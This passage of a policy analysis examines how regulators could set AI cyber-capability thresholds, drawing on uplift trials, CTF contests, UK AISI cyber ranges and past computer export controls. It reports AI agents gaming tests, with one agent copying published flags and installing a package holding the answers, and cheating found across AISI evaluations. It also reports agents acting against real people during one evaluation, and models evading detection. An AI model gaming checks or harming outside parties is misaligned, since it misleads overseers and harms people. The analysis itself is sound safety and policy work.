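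Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a trial tests three attack chains in two skill groups and the six results are independent, it has a 26% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. A law should therefore require the developer and regulator to agree on the main outcome before the trial starts, so that neither can later pick the result that suits it.

### Results that go out of date

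When RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, the models used in it were well behind the frontier. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the frontier's time horizon would have roughly quadrupled since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that researchers have to recruit new participants to repeat a human trial with a new model, whereas they can simply rerun an automated test.

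RAND reran the trial's challenges with Claude Code in place of the participants, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck. In less than a year, attacks that almost nobody in the trial could complete had become feasible for anyone able to install the software.

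The retest changed the tools as well as the models. The original participants had chatbots, whereas Claude Code can run commands itself. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which made that attack easier than a fresh attempt. Even with these differences, the May result is still a poor guide to current risk, because real attackers can use agents and may also find systems that someone else has already broken into.

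In a comparable biology trial with 153 novices in mid-2025, 5.2% of those with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). A finding of no uplift should therefore expire when a substantially better model or tool appears.

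### Safeguards as part of the measurement

In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. About one AI user in five therefore lost time to repeated refusals. The trial tested the models with their safeguards in place, so its results can't show how much uplift the same models would give someone who had removed or bypassed those safeguards.

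Testers should leave the model's safeguards in place if the law is meant to control the sale of a product, but remove the safeguards if it is meant to control open-weight release or protection against theft, because an attacker with the weights can do the same. A trial could test the model both with and without safeguards by adding a third group, which would require about 50% more participants.

Safeguards can also change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone working on a cybersecurity study who saw the same model start refusing more requests after an update. Participants who joined later would then have used a different product from those who joined earlier. Yu and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by choosing a model that rarely refused requests during authorised testing, which may be one reason they found more uplift than RAND.

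### Agents that need almost no help

Uplift trials assume that a person carries out the attack and AI assists, but agents weaken that assumption. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an inexperienced hacker had breached 14 companies, with AI agents doing most of the work. These cases have no control group, so they can't show how much the attackers would have achieved without AI, but they show that novices are already using agents for real attacks.

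When an agent can complete an attack by itself, anyone with unrestricted access to it can succeed at least as often by simply handing over the task. P(*a*, B + M) is then at least P(M), which gives a minimum for the uplift:

uplift ≥ P(M) − P(*a*, B).

If novices without AI complete an attack 2% of the time and the agent completes it 95% of the time, the uplift is at least 93 percentage points. Testers can estimate P(M) by running the agent repeatedly, without recruiting anyone. They can also reuse an existing control group's results for each new model, as long as the control group worked without AI and the targets stay the same.

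This shortcut can show that a model has crossed a relative threshold, but not that it is below one. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the agent alone never reached the internal network, so the formula would have given a minimum uplift of zero or less, when the actual uplift was 50 points. Human trials are still necessary for attacks the model can't complete alone. Human trials can't measure the danger from a model that attacks without any human attacker, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

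## Capture-the-flag contests between AI systems and human teams

A regulator could set a relative threshold at the level of a skilled human team. Checking whether a model had matched the team would not require an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. Organisers already hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests a year that might serve as a test. They usually release a set of separate challenges and award points for each flag, and the scoreboard ranks every entrant on the same challenges. However, a team's rank depends on who else entered, and by 2026 many of the other entrants were using AI.

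### GPT-5 in three contests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests in 2025. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report that they pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short prompt asking for a full solution, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT sometimes got a solution wrong but corrected it on the first try when shown the error message. The model therefore worked almost alone, with a person passing along files and error messages. The organisers had written the challenges for these contests, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

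| Contest | GPT-5's place | Active teams | Share of teams below GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 | 92% |

GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS qualifier, one of the year's hardest contests, and finished immediately behind the team ranked third in the world and immediately ahead of the team ranked seventh.

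Palisade calculated the 93% by dividing the number of teams ranked below GPT-5 by the number of active teams, meaning those that solved at least one challenge ((368 − 25) / 368). Another 347 teams registered but solved nothing, and counting them raises the figure to 97%. A law restricting any model able to beat 95% of entrants would therefore have applied to GPT-5 only if it counted those 347 teams.

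Palisade's summary overstates the result by describing GPT-5 as outperforming 93% of humans. The contest ranked teams, and a team needed only one flag to count as active. GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across all three contests, but a few solves are enough for a high percentile when the challenges are very hard.

### Other AI entries

Palisade had already opened two contests to AI developers in March 2025, both with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges in code-breaking and reverse engineering that an agent could solve without contacting another machine. Palisade chose challenges that it expected AI to solve about half the time. In the second, Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required interaction with external machines. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*,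 report how the same agents did in each:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 solved, 20th place | 20 of 62 solved, 859th place |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 of 20 solved, 21st place | 5 of 62 solved, 2,496th place |

Palisade's agent fell so far in the second contest, a week after the first, because its tools were not built for external machines. Its result there reflects poor elicitation more than a lack of hacking ability. Elicitation didn't always take much work, however. In the first contest, an entrant with 17 hours of preparation solved the same 19 challenges as CAI's agent, which its developers had spent about 500 hours on.

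A small contest can produce a higher percentile than GPT-5's. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI system that won a four-hour university contest in November 2025, with 215 points to the runner-up's 205. Only 22 teams solved any challenges, so by Palisade's method the winner finished ahead of 95% of the teams. That doesn't show that the system is better at hacking than GPT-5, which faced some of the world's best teams.

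Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude solved no challenges in two elite contests in April 2025, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the DEF CON finals. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved none, so a single solve would have put Claude ahead of all those teams.

### What a rank depends on

A hypothetical example shows the difference between a model's score and the effect of the other entrants. A model scores 1,200 points on a fixed set of challenges. Of the 400 human teams that attempt the same set, 20 are professional, 80 come from universities and 300 are beginners. Eighteen professional teams and 22 university teams outscore the model.

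| Who enters | Human teams | Teams above the model | Share of teams below the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 40 | 90% |
| Professionals and universities | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Professionals only | 20 | 18 | 10% |

The model solved the same challenges each time, but whether it crosses a threshold of "better than 75% of human teams" depends on whether beginners enter. A developer could therefore keep the model under the threshold by choosing a contest with few beginners, and a regulator that wanted to restrict the model could choose a contest with many.

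Team size also varies widely. In Cyber Apocalypse, 18,369 players formed 8,129 teams, or just over two people per team. One joint Brazilian team in the 2026 DEF CON qualifier had roughly 73 active participants, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). An AI entrant has no natural team size, because its operator can run many copies at once. In AI vs. Humans, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude on different challenges and could have run one on each challenge.

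Short time limits tend to favour AI. In a contest organised by Airbnb in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Speed can also decide ties. Claude came 30th in AI vs. Humans after a researcher started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

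The number of attempts also affects contest results. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, and 89% in ten. Human teams can also try again, but they tire and run out of time, whereas a developer can buy more attempts. A threshold based on contests would have to limit attempts or spending.

### Public solutions and old challenges

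Contest challenges soon stop being new because players publish their solutions. A model may memorise these during training, which researchers call contamination, or look them up during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) studied both problems using older models, such as GPT-4.1. The models solved 14.4% of challenges in a public collection from 2017 to 2023, but only 6.3% in five live contests.

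Some of that gap may exist because the live challenges were harder, so Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to ignore anything they remembered about the old challenges. The share solved fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Models can't reliably ignore what they remember, and the instruction may also have suppressed useful knowledge, but the drop suggests that memory was helping.

There is more direct evidence of agents looking up answers. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or follow a published solution. In one case, the agent installed a software package containing the answers to the whole collection and read the flag from it. Human players also search the web, so banning web searches would make the test less realistic.

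Live contests avoid most contamination, but nobody can rerun one later to test a newer model on equal terms. Lee and colleagues built a system that partly solves this by letting several agents enter the same contest through one account. Each agent sees only its own progress, and the system forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the extra agents barely affect the human rankings. A regulator could use the system to compare an old model and a new one on the same fresh challenges.

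### Solve times and skill tiers

Cybench, a widely used collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level contests, allows AI systems to be compared with human teams without a live contest. Each task has a first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. A regulator could use these times to define a threshold such as "solves tasks that took the fastest team two hours".

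The fastest team can be much faster than a typical one. On a code-breaking challenge in the ASIS qualifier, the first human team finished in 25 minutes, while the median time among the 32 teams that solved it was 5 hours 52 minutes. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, which was slower than the best team but about ten times faster than the median. However, the human times ran from the challenge's release, so they could include sleep or work on other challenges.

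Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task. "Every task" needs a definition, because *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a 39-task version that omits one task for licensing reasons.

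AISI instead sorts its challenges into four skill tiers, from technical non-expert to expert. AISI reports that models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's score on its own capture-the-flag exercise nearly tripled in three months of 2025.

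The 73% is Mythos Preview's success rate on tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience, not the share of experts it beat. To compare the model with experts, AISI would also need experts' success rate under equivalent limits. The model had up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so people would need a comparable allowance of hours. AISI also cautions that even its expert challenges test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain many steps across a network.

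Skill tiers do have one advantage over contest ranks. Adding 300 beginners to the test would leave the model's score unchanged.

### When the human teams use AI

The strongest evidence that the human baseline is moving comes from picoCTF, an annual contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students but opens to everyone. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of the contest's results and found an abrupt change in 2026.

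| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 81% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 | 0 |
| Median time until the first team solved a hard challenge | About 40 minutes | 5 minutes |

Kearns and colleagues could not see which players used AI, but they consider AI use the most plausible cause. They argue that the challenges were no easier, that leaked answers usually produce later bursts of solves among weaker teams, and that an influx of talent would have raised returning players' results too.

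Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF 2025, in the top 3%, by solving 32 of 41 challenges. In 2026, a model that solved all but one challenge could not have reached the top 50. The 2026 first-solve times would also be misleading as a measure of how long challenges take humans, because they would suggest that a good team needs only five minutes for a hard challenge that might have taken a good team 40 minutes in 2025.

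Among human players who returned to picoCTF before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that many in the later group had to improve just to keep their place, though that group was also larger and probably less specialised.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a November 2025 contest, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but the ratio was 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best team with AI. Teams weren't randomly assigned, so these ratios don't measure uplift, but they show that comparing AI with a skilled team can lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with an average team.

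Organisers have responded in several ways:

- UMassCTF created a separate division in 2026 that allows chatbots but bans agents that solve a challenge with no meaningful human involvement. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) explains that it relies on an honour system and offers no prizes, to reduce the temptation to cheat.
- LakeCTF, a Swiss contest, bans generative AI entirely, including code completion. Its final takes place in person, with 80 participants in ten teams (EPFL).
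- NorthSec asked players in 2026 to report their use of AI when they submitted a flag. cryptax, in *CTFs and AI*, notes that they don't have to tell the truth.

Bans on AI in online contests are hard to enforce. BYUCTF, an American contest that prohibited AI in 2026, disqualified 65 teams for various kinds of cheating before it could fill a top-ten leaderboard. One of its organisers, camel4, says in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) that AI use was often difficult to prove. The veteran university team ENOFLAG concludes in its retrospective, *Poster* (2026), that organisers can't effectively ban AI and that contests are becoming a race to spend the most on it.

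If human teams are allowed to use the model being tested, it should never beat them by much, because they can give it the challenges to solve. A threshold of "better than a skilled team" would then be almost impossible to cross, however dangerous the model became.

People don't always use AI well enough for this to hold. Tang and colleagues gave participants in a university contest a chat assistant with a choice of language models, including several versions of Claude. They also ran autonomous agents based on the same Claude models on the same 17 challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 points for about $95 and would have come second. Many of the human teams got little help from the assistant because their prompts were vague. But when the agent's developers stepped in on the five challenges it had failed, they solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to win the contest.

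### Unaided teams or a fixed score

A regulator could stop AI from raising the human baseline either by testing teams without AI each year or by fixing a human score in advance. Suppose a skilled team solves 12 of 20 challenges in the first year and the best model solves 11. In the second year, on new but equally difficult challenges, the best model solves 15, teams that use it solve 17, and teams without AI solve only 10 because they have had less practice working without it.

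| How the law defines the human level | Level in year 1 | Level in year 2 | Does the year 2 model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams using any AI they like | 12 | 17 | No |
| Unaided teams, tested each year | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Score fixed in year 1 | 12 | 12 | Yes |

If the baseline is AI-assisted teams, the model solves four more challenges than its predecessor but goes from one challenge short of the threshold to two. Testing unaided teams each year avoids this, but if human skills fade, the threshold drops. The first year's model, with its 11 solves, would then cross it in year 2 without having changed. A fixed score avoids both problems, but it requires challenges that stay secret and equally difficult.

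The fixed score is the better choice, provided that it is based on the results of unaided people. A regulator could recruit skilled teams for a supervised contest like LakeCTF's final, specify the team size and number of hours, and record their results on unpublished challenges. When it needed new challenges, it could ask unaided teams to attempt both sets. If they solved 12 of the old challenges and nine of the new ones, a threshold of 12 on the old set would become nine on the new set. The law would also have to specify the model's tools, number of attempts and spending limit. Like any frozen baseline, the threshold would then be absolute, although it was derived from human results.

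## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test the whole attack, because an attacker who can solve every kind of contest challenge may still fail to combine those skills into a break-in. AISI has published results for three ranges, called The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Each could serve as an absolute threshold of the form "the model can take over this network without help". By November 2026, models had completed all three.

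AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved to custom-built networks because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely represented the monitoring that attackers face.

### The three networks

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts with a foothold in the network but no login details, and must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, such as mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next, and estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score.

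Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The range also includes ordinary IT systems.

Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the range's protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that blocks malicious activity on individual machines. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, again without login details, and has to gain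 administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain.

AISI planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted way in. A model may therefore fail on Zero Energy because there was no route to find, whereas a model that failed on an earlier range had missed one. If a model succeeds on Zero Energy, it can't have done so by guessing what the designers had in mind.

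### Results so far

AISI first reported a completed range in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. In May, AISI added results for a newer version of the same model. AISI published results for the third range on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate in each case.

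| Published | Model | Range | Completed runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
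| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

GPT-5.5 appears twice because the published figures differ. Digital Today reported two successes in AISI's original evaluation, while AISI reported three in its May post without explaining the change. GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

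OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Its failures are informative because the two Astra models beat the network. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

### What ten runs can establish

If a model's true success rate on a range is *p*, the probability that it completes exactly *k* of ten independent runs is

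C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. The interval for three successes ends at the rates where that result would become surprising. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would complete three or more runs only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65.2% would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Three successes are therefore consistent with any success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two with any rate from about 3% to 56%. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the results can't show that a model with three successes is better than one with two. It also makes little difference which of the two figures for GPT-5.5 is right.

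Even the increase from three successes with the older Mythos Preview to six with the newer one is inconclusive on its own. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one could not, and this is better evidence of improvement.

More runs would help, and they are cheap compared with recruiting people. The formula used earlier for uplift trials gives about 40 runs per model to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one, and about 290 to distinguish 20% from 30%. A run of The Last Ones cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, so 290 runs would cost about $25,000.

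Small samples matter most when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose L is 50% and a model crosses it by completing at least five of ten runs. A model with a true rate of 65% would miss the threshold 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 35% would cross it 25% of the time. A threshold of "at least one success" has a different problem, because more attempts make a model more likely to cross it, as in contests.

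Even a low success rate may be dangerous enough to cross a red line. At $85 a run, each completed attack costs about $1,200 at a 7% success rate and about $130 at 65%. Many criminals could afford either if failed attempts had no other consequences, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

The intervals cover only repeated attempts at the same network. Twelve successes out of twelve show that GPT-6.2 Astra reliably beats Zero Energy, but AISI has a sample of one network for the claim that it can beat hardened company networks in general. Repeating the test also can't correct for a flaw in the network, since every run has the same flaw.

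### What a pass depends on

Zero Energy did contain such a flaw. AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models therefore skipped a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test. The flaw makes the exercise more realistic in one respect, because real companies misconfigure routers too, and this mistake got past a specialist builder and a government design review. But a threshold based on this result would be "can take over this network from a better starting position than intended", which is weaker than the one specified.

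The network was also less hardened than it could have been. AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login credentials, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy still gives a more precise definition of "hardened" than any company threshold does, because a regulator could write all these conditions down, but the definition would have to include the disabled features and missing updates.

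Whether a model passes also depends on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy. A limit of 50 million, which AISI used for its harder capture-the-flag tasks, would have turned at least six of the model's 12 successes into failures. A 24-hour limit would have done the same to at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes.

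Elicitation also includes the model's tools and instructions. In Zero Energy, the models received the objective and no further guidance. AISI says better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

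It is harder to decide how much internet access to give agents. Real attackers have it, so AISI had allowed it in some evaluations. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy runs in November took place after these changes. Restricting access makes tests safer but less realistic, and a model with freer access to outside tools and documentation might do better. Scores from before and after a change in the rules may therefore not be comparable.

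Someone also has to check how the model passed. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A regulator that checked only whether the model reached the objective could mistake a shortcut through the test environment for a successful attack.

### Whole attacks and single tasks

Ranges are useful mainly because they test whether a model can sustain a long attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail at putting the tasks in order, following a branching plan or recovering from their own mistakes. These failures suggest that single-task tests overestimate the risk, since a model would look more capable on them than it is in a full attack, but Irregular concludes that such tests underestimate it.

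Having to chain steps together lowers a model's chance of completing an attack. In a simplified case where a model completes each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with the same probability *r*, and one failure ends the run, it completes the whole attack with probability r³².

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
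| 99% | 72% |

Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Still, a model can go from finishing three attempts in ten to finishing six by improving about two percentage points per step, a change that could easily go unnoticed in a test of single tasks. For the same reason, a threshold based on finishing the range gives little warning. A model with a 90% success rate per step would almost never finish, but a modest improvement would let it finish regularly.

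Partial scores give earlier warning than completed attacks. Before Mythos Preview, the best model on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A regulator could require a developer to prepare safeguards when a model regularly gets halfway, though the step count depends on how the designers divided up the attack.

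Partial scores can also mislead about which skill a model lacks. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. If a red line on attacks against critical infrastructure had used Cooling Tower as its test, the model would have been under the threshold in April, even though the test hadn't measured its ability to attack industrial systems.

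According to AISI, the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and short tasks had not revealed it either. A threshold that refers to "novel" attacks, as OpenAI's does, needs evidence of this kind, which a range with a planted route is poorly suited to provide.

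All three ranges leave out much of what an attacker would meet in a real company. Zero Energy, for example, is small and lacks the cloud-based identity service that most organisations now rely on. It has no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems. Some of these omissions make the range easier than a real network and others make it harder, so a pass could overstate or understate what the model could do elsewhere.

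### Tests with defenders

The ranges' most important omission is active defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had none, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out.

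A security team could matter partly because the attacks take hours. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that noticed every intrusion and expelled the model after eight hours would have stopped at least half of the 12 runs, but not the fastest one.

Whether a team would notice depends on how well the model hides. Irregular tested this separately with short tasks:

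| Irregular's short tasks, average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden. Performance on Zero Energy depends much more on breaking in than on staying hidden, so the gap between the two models might be narrower on a range with an alert security team. This is a guess based on short tasks, and testing it would require a defended range.

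Other researchers have started to build such ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that models could alter their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines, but left warning signs when under pressure from defenders. The models' results also varied a lot from run to run. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets out a way to measure what defenders contribute. It first confirmed that its attacking agent could take over every machine in a set of undefended commercial ranges. It then compared attacks on other networks with and without AI defenders, testing several defensive strategies on the same infrastructure. Sperisen and colleagues likewise recommend adding active defenders, because they expect models to saturate passive targets soon.

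Adding defenders would make the test more realistic, but it would also make an absolute threshold drift. A better AI defender would lower the attacking model's score even if that model hadn't changed, just as hardened products do when they improve from year to year. A regulator could avoid this by always using the same version of the AI defender. Human defenders are harder to hold constant because they learn from each attack and different teams have different skills.

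### How long the ranges lasted

Early in 2026, AISI published results for seven models on its first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. None had completed either. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, and a newer version of it finished Cooling Tower in May. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a new range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra completed in four days of testing, from 10 to 13 November. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress of frontier models as a change in the risk to every organisation.

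Five months is slightly longer than the frontier's time horizon takes to double, which AISI estimated in February at 4.7 months. If testers design a range to be just beyond today's best model, they should expect the best model's time horizon to have doubled by the time the range is ready. They have to design ranges well beyond the frontier, where it is hardest to judge what will be difficult.

Saturation is a bigger problem for measuring progress than for applying an absolute threshold. Zero Energy's pass rate can no longer distinguish the two Astra models, since both always succeed, but an absolute threshold only requires evidence that a model can take over the network. Time and cost still distinguish the models, as GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less per run. A regulator could therefore add a stricter level for models that finish within a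 day or for less than $200.

Replacing the range is more dangerous. Suppose a law restricts any model that can complete "AISI's hardest range", which was Cooling Tower in May and Zero Energy in December. A model that always completes Cooling Tower but never completes Zero Energy would be over the threshold in May and under it in December, with the same abilities. The threshold would look absolute on each test day but rise with the frontier, because AISI builds harder ranges in response to better models. GPT-5.6 Sol could fall below the new threshold because it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it had solved 34 of Irregular's challenges against real products.

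Keeping the same range indefinitely also has drawbacks. The Last Ones is now within reach of an open-weight model, so it no longer identifies unusually dangerous systems. Zero Energy will get easier even if AISI leaves it unchanged, since people will find flaws in its ageing software and later models may train on AISI's published account of how it was solved. If AISI instead fixes the router, installs the missing updates and turns the Windows protections back on, it will have a different test under the same name, and the 23 successful runs will be little guide to how models would perform on it.

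A regulator could avoid the worst of this by treating the ranges as separate, permanent levels. Completing The Last Ones would trigger one set of safeguards, and completing Zero Energy would trigger a stricter set. A new range would add a level above them without cancelling those below. Each level would need a version number and fixed conditions for tokens, time, tools, starting access and number of runs. When a range became too old to run fairly, AISI could test one group of models on both the old version and its replacement, then set the new pass mark so that the same models passed both.

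## US export controls on computers as a precedent

US export controls on computers show how a single numerical threshold can change as a technology spreads. From 1992 the US government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and over the next ten years it raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. The threshold was absolute in form, because a computer either reached the stated speed or didn't. But officials based each new threshold mainly on what other countries could already buy or build, so in practice it rose like a relative threshold with a moving baseline.

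The controls were meant to stop adversaries from using Western machines for work such as designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that the two countries began with a list of the ten or so fastest machines and switched to a numerical definition of a supercomputer in 1991.

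### The rise from 195 to 190,000

The controls measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which exporters could calculate without running the computer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, explains the method. Exporters first calculated each processing element's speed from the time it took to do basic arithmetic. For an element limited to fixed-point arithmetic (roughly, whole numbers), the speed was 1 divided by three times the addition time in microseconds, so an addition time of 0.01 microseconds gave about 33 MTOPS. They then adjusted for word length, the number of bits the element handled at once, and combined the results for all the elements.

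The table draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, and on reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The first two figures defined a supercomputer. The later ones are the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to export to "tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

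| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New agreement with Japan (the US had wanted 2,000) |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Spread of fast computers, as described in the Stanford study |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Rapid technological change |
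| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Growing access to computing power, including through linked machines |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Expected arrival of a new type of server |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in the last two and a half years of this period. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

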